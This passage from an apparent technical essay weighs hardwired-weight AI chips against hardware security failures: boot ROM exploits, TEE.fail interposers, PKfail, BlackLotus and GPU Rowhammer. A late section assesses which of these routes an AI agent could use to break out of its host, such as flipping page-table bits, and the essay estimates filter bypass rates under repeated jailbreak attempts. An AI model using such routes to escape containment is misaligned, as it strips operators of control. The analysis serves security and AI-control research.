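That early choice may have made the model much less accurate. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, tested Taalas's public service by asking it to continue the openings of public documents. They compared the tokens it chose with those chosen by the original Llama 3.1 8B and by 35 compressed versions whose quality they had measured. From this they estimated that the chip's model needs 14.6% more bits than the original to encode the same text (95% interval 12.5% to 16.9%), meaning it predicts text less well. By their estimate,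 the chip's 8-billion-weight model is about as good as one with 1.7 billion weights. They work for Exstill, a competitor of Taalas, and these estimates are indirect because the service doesn't provide the model's probabilities. If the estimates are right, much of the HC1's speed comes from running a worse model.

### Fixing the architecture but not the weights

Exstill's own design fixes only the architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers and the order of the operations. A GPU receives these as a long series of small programs for every token, while Exstill's chip has them built into its circuits. The weights go into memory on the chip, beside the arithmetic circuits, and the owner can load new ones. A new model release with the same architecture therefore needs no new masks.

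Manohararajah and Thangarasa's figures suggest that unchangeable weights aren't necessary for most of the energy saving. They calculated the energy needed for the arithmetic alone in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. With about 16,000 tokens of text, each new token takes 3.60 billion multiplications and additions, at 246 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) for each pair:

3.60 × 10⁹ × 246 × 10⁻¹⁵ J ≈ 0.89 millijoules.

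One study measured 994 millijoules per token on an NVIDIA B300 serving one user, and proposed a design that would run the same model on 3.0 millijoules per token. That is about 1/330 of the GPU's energy and 3.4 times the minimum for that arithmetic, even though the design's weights can still be replaced. A hardwired chip could use less energy with simpler multipliers, but there isn't much left to save.

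Loadable weights take up more space than fixed ones. The HC1 holds 8 billion weights on 815 mm² of silicon. Exstill's design for Qwen3-1.7B, in a newer process, holds 1.7 billion weights and one 16,000-token conversation on at most 575 mm². Even that area may be too small. In Liu and colleagues' layout, 320 MB of fast rewritable memory takes up 136 mm². At that density, Qwen's weights alone would need about 730 mm² at one byte each, more than the whole chip. Manohararajah and Thangarasa keep their storage method secret, but to fit, it must be denser than Liu and colleagues' memory or use fewer bits per weight. They haven't manufactured the chip, and they estimate that better GPU software would roughly halve its advantage over the B300.

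An AI system on a chip with fixed circuits and loadable weights could still rewrite itself. It couldn't add a layer to the circuits, but it could fine-tune a copy of its weights elsewhere and load the result. To prevent this, the owner would need a write-protect switch or a signature check on the loading path. The chip would then rely on a small fixed root of trust, as an ordinary server does.

### How much a writable share costs

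Adapters give a hardwired chip the kind of small writable portion that Wright and colleagues suggest. The adapter for the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 125 MB. At the density of Liu and colleagues' memory, it would need about 53 mm², or 6.5% of a chip the size of the HC1. That seems a small area to give up for being able to adjust the model.

Making every parameter writable is much harder in the analog devices that Wright and colleagues consider. The designer has to add paths to carry new values in and circuits to switch between reading and writing. Some memories also need a higher voltage for writing, and some need feedback to correct errors during writing. Wright and colleagues report that existing chips that calculate inside programmable analog memory hold fewer than 100 million parameters each, while the HC1 holds 8 billion in fixed digital form.

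*Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (Kamal and Pedram, 2026) quantifies the overhead of writable weights in superconducting circuits, which work a few degrees above absolute zero. The circuits generate small images, such as handwritten digits. Each weight is a threshold from 0 to 255. At every step, the circuit compares the threshold with a random number and passes on one of two signals, depending on which number is larger.

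A circuit that compares a number with a fixed threshold can be simple. To test whether an 8-bit number is below 128, for example, it only has to check the first bit. If the threshold is writable, the circuit needs a full comparator that can handle any value. Kamal and Pedram estimate that writable weights would increase the logic in a small network 6.8-fold, from 0.50 million to 3.4 million junctions (the basic switching elements), and in a larger one 11-fold, from 2.8 million to 31 million.

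The memory for the weights comes on top of this. Kamal and Pedram describe it as the main overhead of making the design reprogrammable, but their own figures show that the extra logic takes far more junctions. The larger network has 183,000 bits of weights at 12 to 16 junctions each, or 2.2 to 2.9 million in total, while the extra logic takes about 28 million. These ratios don't carry over to ordinary silicon, where rewritable memory is far easier to build. Kamal and Pedram have also only simulated the circuits, not made them.

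The table compares what an update involves in each design.

| Design | What software can change | What a new main model needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | All weights and the architecture | A new file | In wide use |
| Exstill | All weights | A new file if the architecture is the same; otherwise a new chip | Circuit simulations by the company |
| Taalas HC1 | Adapters and the length of text | A new chip with two changed layers; two months, on the company's claim | Working chip, but no second model to test the claim |
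| Hardwired-Neurons | The embedding table, but none of the main weights | 160 new masks, at about $44.3 million in all | Layout and simulation |
| Physical foundation model | Perhaps a small share of the parameters | A new device | Rough calculations |

### Repairing a model that nobody can rewrite

Hardwiring a model protects it from software tampering but also prevents software from repairing its faults. Suppose a company runs 1,000 hardwired chips in its data centre and has sold another 10,000 to a maker of home robots. Three weeks after the launch, a researcher finds that the model will explain how to make a poison if the request looks like a crossword clue. If the weights were ordinary ones, the company could train a corrected version, test it and send it out as a signed update. Because they are hardwired, it has four options.

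**Loading an adapter.** The company could train an adapter that makes the model refuse these requests and send it to every chip. This might take only a few days, but the repair could be incomplete. When Fallah and colleagues trained an adapter to make a model follow its rules under pressure, the model still broke them about a quarter of the time. The company would also have to repeat its other safety tests, since the adapter might weaken the model's other refusals.

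The repair is easy to remove. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the HC1 keeps adapters in SRAM, memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The host computer therefore has to reload the adapter at every start. A robot that starts without it has the original fault, and anyone who controls the host, including an AI system that had taken it over, could leave the adapter out on purpose. To prevent this, the company would need secure boot on the host, with start-up code that blocks use of the chip until the signed adapter is loaded. A repaired chip would then depend on the host's software even though its main weights were fixed.

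A separate model could read each answer and block any that described a poison. Manohararajah and Thangarasa trained a guard model for this kind of work, with 4 billion weights and support for six languages. It scored within one point of the best open guard model on a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms, and it flagged fewer than half as many harmless prompts. They expect it to return a result in a millisecond or less on their chip, so it would hardly slow the conversation. The guard's weights are loadable, so the company could keep improving the filter while the main model stayed the same.

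A filter will still miss some answers, and a very fast model gives an attacker more chances. When a writer for the hardware news site CNX Software tried the HC1's public chatbot, it answered ordinary questions at about 15,000 to 16,000 tokens a second. At 16,000, a 500-token answer takes about 0.03 seconds. If the filter catches 90% of harmful answers and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 22 attempts gets through is

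1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%,

and the model can write all 22 answers in about 0.7 seconds. The company could limit how often each user may ask, and attempts at the same trick wouldn't really be independent. But it would be unwise to rely on a filter alone for a fault that could kill someone.

The company can immediately switch off the 1,000 chips in its own data centre and move their work to GPUs, if it has enough of them. It can't switch off the robots unless their makers built in a way to do so. Licences that expire, as in Petrie's off-switch design, would eventually stop the robots, but every owner would lose a working robot because of a fault that few people would ever trigger.

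Making new chips, known as a respin, removes the fault from the weights themselves. On the estimates above, a respin would cost tens of millions of dollars for a large model and take at least two months. Somebody would then have to replace the old chips, which is routine in a data centre but slow and expensive in 10,000 homes. Some of the old chips would keep running until that work was finished.

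A sensible company would probably combine these measures. It would withdraw the chips it controls, or put a strict filter in front of them, while it trained and tested an adapter. It would then correct the main weights in the next version. If it replaces its chips every year, the faulty weights could stay in service for another 49 weeks. An earlier respin would shorten that time but cost perhaps $44.3 million more.

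The cost of new masks gives a company with a hardwired model a reason to call a minor fault tolerable, when a developer with ordinary weights could afford to correct it as soon as someone reported it. It also gives the company a reason to test much more thoroughly before manufacturing anything. Hardwiring is safer on balance only if this extra testing finds more faults than the slower repairs leave in place, and nobody has operated hardwired models long enough to tell.

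### Keys and certificates need replacing too

A small fixed root avoids most of this problem because the model stays in an ordinary file. But the root depends on keys, which its owner may have to replace.

The firmware in Windows PCs uses certificates to decide which bootloaders it may run. A certificate is a signed file that links a public key to its owner, usually with an expiry date. Microsoft's original certificates for Secure Boot, the PC version of this check, dated from 2011. Two expired in June 2026, and the one used to verify Windows' own bootloader expired in October. Microsoft had created replacements in 2023 but had to get them into the firmware of PCs from many manufacturers. It couldn't do this entirely by itself, because one of the new certificates can be added only with a signature from the company that controls the PC's top-level key, normally the manufacturer.

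PCs that missed the update kept working, since the firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a bootloader. But if someone later finds a flaw in an old bootloader, Microsoft has to distribute a corrected version and add the old one to a list of banned programs. Once Microsoft signs both with the new keys, a PC that has only the old certificates can't accept them, and an attacker can keep using the flaw there.

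If the 2011 certificates had been in mask ROM, no PC could have moved to the new keys. PC firmware keeps them in rewritable memory, which made the change possible but also exposes them to attackers who can write to that memory. The same trade-off applies to an AI server that accepts only signed weights. AI chips may be retired before a 15-year certificate expires, but a thief could copy a signing key at any time, and the owner would then need to replace the key quickly.

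One compromise is to fix several keys at the factory. The chip stores a digest of each key in its fuses, and burning a further fuse retires a key permanently. If a thief copies the first private key, the owner retires it and signs with the second. With four keys, the owner can do this three times.

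## How fixed and isolated hardware has held up under attack

Retiring a stolen key by burning a fuse works only if the boot ROM that reads the fuses is sound and nobody else can burn them. Real products have violated both conditions. Manufacturers have also lost signing keys, left valid signatures on flawed programs, and encrypted memory in a way that attackers can exploit with a cheap circuit board. In every case below, the attackers exploited a mistake already in the mask ROM or attacked something else the protection relied on, without rewriting the ROM itself.

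### Mistakes in code that nobody can change

In April 2018, independent researchers published a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch console. The boot ROM was supposed to start only signed software, but its recovery mode, which loads software over a USB cable, didn't properly check the length of one kind of message. Anyone with the console and a cable could use this flaw to run unsigned software. Nintendo couldn't repair the millions of consoles it had already sold. The chip accepts small corrections to its boot ROM through fuses burned at the factory, so later consoles shipped without the flaw.

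A similar flaw in Apple's boot ROMs, known as checkm8, became public in September 2019. It affected phones from the iPhone 4S of 2011 to the iPhone X of 2017, and again the attacker needed the device and a cable. Apple corrected the boot ROM in later chips, but no update can repair the older ones. However, the attacker's code disappeared when the phone restarted. On all but the oldest models, a separate security processor also protected the keys to the owner's data, so the flaw didn't unlock a phone by itself.

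Neither flaw would be much use to software running on the device, because the attack starts with connecting a cable. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to exploit a boot ROM flaw in EPYC Milan, a generation of AMD server processors. Each contains a small security processor that has its own boot ROM and signs the attestation reports for confidential virtual machines. The attack assumes someone who controls all the ordinary software on the server and can write to the flash chip that holds its firmware. On many servers, an administrator can write to that chip remotely.

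AMD had planned for flaws in the firmware above the boot ROM. Each firmware version signs its reports with a different key, so a server running an old version shouldn't be able to pass as an updated one. The keys come from a secret number in the chip's fuses, called the root seed. In simplified form,

seed for version v = root seed hashed 255 − v times.

Version 6 receives a seed that has been hashed 249 times, and version 7 receives one that has been hashed 248 times. Hashing version 7's seed once more gives version 6's, but the hash can't be reversed to get version 7's seed from version 6's. A flaw in version 6 therefore exposes the keys only for that version and older ones. But anyone who learns the root seed can calculate the key for every version.

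Shen and Qin extracted the root seed. They first used the boot ROM flaw to run their own code on the security processor, then found that AMD had protected the fuses against reading but not properly against writing. A burned fuse is permanent, but a blank one can still be burned unless the hardware locks it. They found two ways to get the seed by burning fuses that AMD had meant to leave alone. With the seed, an attacker can forge a report that claims any firmware version.

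AMD disclosed the boot ROM flaw in 2021, and AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the new exploit as a legacy attack that newer firmware prevents. The newer firmware prevents it only while installed, and according to Shen and Qin, the boot ROM does not block a return to older firmware, so an attacker who can write to the flash can put the vulnerable version back. A remote user would normally notice the old version number in the attestation report, but the attacker can use the stolen seed to falsify that number. When Shen and Qin reported the fuse flaw, AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on the earlier flaw. This seems too relaxed, since nobody can remove the earlier flaw from chips already in use.

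The demonstration covers only the first generation of processors with this attestation scheme. For later designs, Shen and Qin recommend adding a hardware lock on the seed's fuses and removing a boot ROM feature that lets customers install their own key. One of their two methods exploits this feature. Manufacturers cannot remove it from existing chips, as they could from ordinary software, because a boot ROM is fixed for the life of the chip.

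### Valid signatures on the wrong software

A flawless boot ROM can still start malicious software if it carries the right signature. In July 2024, the security company Binarly reported a problem it called PKfail. Hundreds of PC and server models, from makers including Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, used a test key as their top-level Secure Boot key. A firmware supplier, American Megatrends, had provided such keys as samples and labelled them "DO NOT TRUST", expecting each manufacturer to replace them with its own. The private half of one of these keys had leaked onto the internet.

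Anyone with that private key and administrator rights on an affected machine could remotely approve their own start-up software. Manufacturers could fix this with a firmware update that installed a new key.

In 2023, the security company ESET confirmed that BlackLotus, a malicious start-up program that criminals began selling in 2022, could get past Secure Boot on a fully updated Windows 11 PC. BlackLotus installed an old Windows bootloader with a flaw that Microsoft had corrected in January 2022. Secure Boot still accepted the old bootloader because it had a valid signature and Microsoft hadn't yet banned it. The attacker needed administrator rights but no stolen signing key or physical access.

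Microsoft was slow to ban the old bootloaders because a ban would also stop older recovery discs from working. It introduced the ban in stages from May 2023, and at first the ban took effect only on PCs whose owners chose to apply it. An AI developer that signs its models could face the same choice if a version turned out to help people make weapons after thousands of customers had built products on it.

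### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment encrypts whatever it stores in main memory, because somebody could tap the wires between the processor and the memory chips. In 2025, researchers published three such attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker puts a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot.

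*TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies the processors' deterministic encryption as a major reason the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks work. The same data at the same address produces the same encrypted value until the key changes. Someone watching the wires can't decrypt a value directly but can recognise one that has appeared before. If a program repeatedly looks up entries in a small table while calculating a signature, the repeated values reveal which entries it used, and the watcher can work out the signing key from those entries.

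Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster: TEE.fail*, built their interposer for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The Intel server they attacked counted as fully trusted and up to date, yet they extracted the key its attestation depends on. They could then sign reports for software running with no protection. They also presented a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, using the forged Intel report to hide its origin.

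Existing processors will keep this weakness because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update to the processor's internal code can't change the circuits that encrypt memory. An earlier Intel design for PCs varied the encryption at every write and resisted this kind of attack, but it supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption to support up to 1 TB on servers. An AI server needs the larger capacity to hold a model's weights.

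Both manufacturers say they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Whether the remaining protection is enough depends on whom the owner distrusts. In a guarded data centre, where the worry is an AI system or a remote intruder, nobody should be able to fit an interposer, and *TEE Anchor* makes the same point about cloud providers. The protection is much too narrow for two rival states that want to check each other's AI servers, because each state can open its own machines at leisure.

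Guarding one building doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can extract a key from a badly guarded server and use it to sign false reports elsewhere. A verifier that accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor is therefore only as safe as the worst-guarded one. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only particular processors in places known to be secure, or check where a machine is before trusting it. Some services have begun to do this.

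O'Gara and colleagues expected such trouble. They point out that manufacturers designed trusted execution environments, fuse counters and similar parts to resist other opponents. If governments used these parts to enforce rules on AI, successful attacks would be worth far more, so attackers would spend more on them.

### Faults in writable weights

Some attacks change a model's weights in memory without writing to them. The DRAM in computers and GPUs stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charge leaks, so the memory must refresh every row of cells at least 15 times a second. Reading one row repeatedly makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. Security researchers call this Rowhammer, and they had studied it on ordinary processors for over a decade before anyone showed it on a separate GPU.

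Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, did so on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. Their attacker is an ordinary user who shares the GPU with the victim and has no special privileges. They found only eight bits that they could flip in the parts of the memory they tested, but one was enough to ruin a model. The weights in their tests were 16-bit numbers, of which five bits hold an exponent. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, so a weight of 0.01 becomes

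0.01 × 65,536 ≈ 655.

Flipping a single bit in a model can produce a number so large that it outweighs everything else in the calculation. In tests on five image-recognition models, one flipped bit reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%. The tests didn't include a language model.

These attacks worked on GPUs with error correction switched off. Some cloud customers switch it off because it uses memory and can slow the GPU. With error correction on, the GPU stores an extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to repair one flipped bit and detect two, but three flipped bits can cause a false repair. NVIDIA recommended turning error correction on, which was enough to protect against the attacks for about a year.

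Error correction no longer fully protects GPU memory against attacks that flip its bits. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a more intense method to cause between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of NVIDIA workstation GPU with error correction off, compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 attack. The flips were so numerous that two fell within the same 16 bytes in 387 places, and three did in two places. With error correction on, the attack caused an error that the A6000 couldn't repair about every hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until somebody reset it. The GPU also takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after it detects such an error, and in that time the attacker's program can still use the corrupted data.

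Flipping bits in its own weights would be a very poor way for an AI system to improve itself, because it couldn't choose freely which bits flip and most changes would do nothing or do harm. Flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which determine which memory each program may use, would be far more useful. Several teams have changed page tables this way to take control of the whole computer, and the 2026 study shows that this is possible even with error correction on. A model allowed to run its own programs on such a GPU might therefore get past the software barriers around it without a software flaw to exploit.

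Both studies attacked GPUs with GDDR6 memory, not the high-bandwidth memory used in the H100 and other large data-centre GPUs. Rechecking the weights every 30 seconds, as Spoczynski and Melara suggest, would catch a bit flip that remained in them, but not a change to a page table.

Weights stored in mask ROM or built into wiring or fixed multipliers shouldn't be exposed to this fault, because they are fixed connections with no stored charge to leak away. This conclusion follows from how the memory works, not from a test on a hardwired chip. It also covers only the fixed parts, so if a design keeps its embedding table or KV cache in DRAM, flipped bits there could still change the model's answers.

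### Hard to alter, but possible to read

A chip can be protected against change but not against copying, or the reverse. For example, someone with a microscope can find and read a hardwired weight because it is a physical structure. Only some integrity checks depend on secrecy. Secure boot needs only a public key on the device, so reading the whole boot ROM doesn't help anyone forge a signature. But attestation needs a private key on the device, so an attacker who can only read, as with TEE.fail, can still make its reports worthless.

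Li estimates that hardwiring a model raises the cost of stealing its weights from $2,000 to more than $50,000. A thief can copy ordinary weights in less than an hour with common software. Hardwired weights have to be recovered by specialists, who remove the chip's layers, photograph each with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. Li expects this to take three to six months for a chip made in an older 28-nanometre process.

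The estimate comes from a list of costs, supported by a 2011 paper on reverse-engineering chips, and nobody has tried the extraction, since the chip doesn't exist. The numbers also don't fit together well. Li puts the rent of a suitable laboratory at $5,000 to $10,000 a day, so $50,000 would pay for ten days at most. Three months at the lower rate would cost

90 days × $5,000 = $450,000,

if the team needed the laboratory the whole time. The lower figure is uncertain too, because Li elsewhere puts the cost of copying ordinary weights at $1,000, or at nothing beyond the thief's time.

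Other factors would make extraction cheaper. Fixed weights produce the same pattern of power use every time, and Li accepts that a thief with about $70,000 of measuring equipment might use this to recover them statistically without opening the chip, although nobody has done this for billions of weights. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and the tools for altering finished chips are getting cheaper, but that particular features are harder to find in large chips with many layers. Whatever the first extraction costs, the thief can then copy the resulting file for almost nothing.

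The hardwired chips designed so far are for open models, whose weights anyone can download, so stealing the weights from a chip is mostly unnecessary. An AI system on such a chip could build an altered successor by downloading the weights and fine-tuning them on other hardware. Secrecy would limit successors only if the developer had never released the model's weights and also guarded its own copies.

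### When the attacker is the AI system

An AI system usually can't open a case or plug in a cable unless it gets a person to do it. The table therefore groups the failures by whether the attack requires someone to be at the machine.

| Failure | Does somebody have to be at the machine? | Can the maker repair machines already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Tegra boot ROM, 2018 | Yes | No |
| Apple boot ROM, 2019 | Yes | No |
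| TEE.fail, 2025 | Yes | No; the memory encryption circuits would have to change |
| BlackLotus, 2022 | No; administrator rights are enough | Yes, by banning old bootloaders |
| PKfail, 2024 | No; administrator rights and a leaked key are enough | Yes, with a new key |
| AMD Milan boot ROM and fuses, 2026 | No; control of the server's software and flash chip is enough | Only in part; an attacker can restore the old firmware |
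| GPU memory faults, 2025 and 2026 | No; permission to run programs on the GPU is enough | Only in part; error correction stops most flips |

Three of the seven cases required physical access, including two of the three boot ROM flaws. In a guarded building, an AI system would have to rely on the other four. An AI agent might plausibly have or gain the access each of those requires, since operators often let coding agents run programs on a GPU, and some give them administrator rights.

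In 2026 evaluations, leading AI models were very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Agents also escaped several software test environments that year, but no public account of these incidents describes an agent changing read-only hardware. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked the study of AI systems that attack their host servers fifth among cost-effective kinds of security work.

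Skill with software matters even for hardware that software can't change, because a boot ROM is also a program. Much of the difficulty of exploiting a flaw can lie in the analysis. AMD's 2021 bulletin gave no technical details of the boot ROM flaw, so Shen and Qin had to work it out from the firmware, and their exploit appeared five years after the bulletin. An AI system that can do such analysis quickly could go through every old bulletin for every chip in a data centre. Flaws that manufacturers left alone because they seemed too hard to exploit would then be worth reassessing.

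O'Gara and colleagues suggest that short product lives limit the damage, because AI chips stay in use for about three years and each new generation can correct the flaws of the last. This helps if attackers need years to find a flaw, but much less if they need weeks. They also suggest using a variety of chip designs, so that one flaw doesn't expose every machine to attack. That would still help against a fast attacker, but it would require designing and checking more fixed code.

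Chips with hardwired models have almost no security record yet. Taalas announced the HC1 only in February 2026, and nobody has had much reason to attack a chip that runs a small public model. The lack of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that it is secure. The boot ROM in the iPhone 4S, for example, was in use for eight years before anyone published its flaw.

### Proving the fixed code correct

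Manufacturers can use AI models to look for flaws before they make a chip. But failing to find flaws doesn't prove there are none, as Anderson said of the teams that tested the Air Force's computers. Formal verification can go further. Engineers specify precisely what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code does it for every possible input. A computer checks each step of the proof.

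The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that the C code does what its specification requires. Ordinary testing had found 16 defects in the kernel, and the verification found another 144. The project took about 20 person-years, including work on reusable tools. Later proofs covered the compiled machine code and showed that the kernel keeps programs out of each other's memory if the system's designers configure it correctly.

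A boot ROM is a good candidate for a proof of correctness because it is small, it never changes, and a mistake in it may last as long as the chip. Engineers can also prove something narrower than full correctness, such as that no input can make the program read or write outside its proper memory. Amazon's engineers have done this for start-up code in the company's data centres. Such a proof would have ruled out the mistakes in the Tegra and Apple boot ROMs. It might not have ruled out AMD's, which concerned how the boot ROM decrypts and authenticates firmware. Ruling that out would have required a proof that the boot ROM never runs code AMD hasn't approved.

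O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could verify every component of an AI chip under every condition, and they recommend starting with the parts that matter most for security. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked formal verification ninth in importance among AI security priorities, just below the secure weight module.

Every proof also rests on assumptions, and several attacks in the table would break them:

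- The original seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as its manual describes. Rowhammer breaks this assumption because memory changes without anyone writing to it. No proof about a program's instructions can prevent that.
- It assumes that the kernel's start-up code and a few hundred lines written directly for the processor are correct. Someone has to check those by other means.
- It assumes that devices which write directly to memory won't overwrite the kernel. GPUs are devices of this kind, so an AI server needs separate hardware that restricts where they can write, and somebody has to configure it correctly.
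- It assumes that the specification asks for the right thing. If AMD's engineers had proved their boot ROM correct on the assumption that nobody could burn the seed's fuses, the proof could have been flawless and the root seed would still have leaked.

Engineers can prove some of these assumptions by verifying the circuits as well as the code. This is realistic for a small root of trust with a simple processor, but not for a whole GPU. The proof would still not cover the choice of keys. Even fully verified PC firmware would have accepted software signed with the PKfail test key, because the manufacturers had installed that key as trusted.
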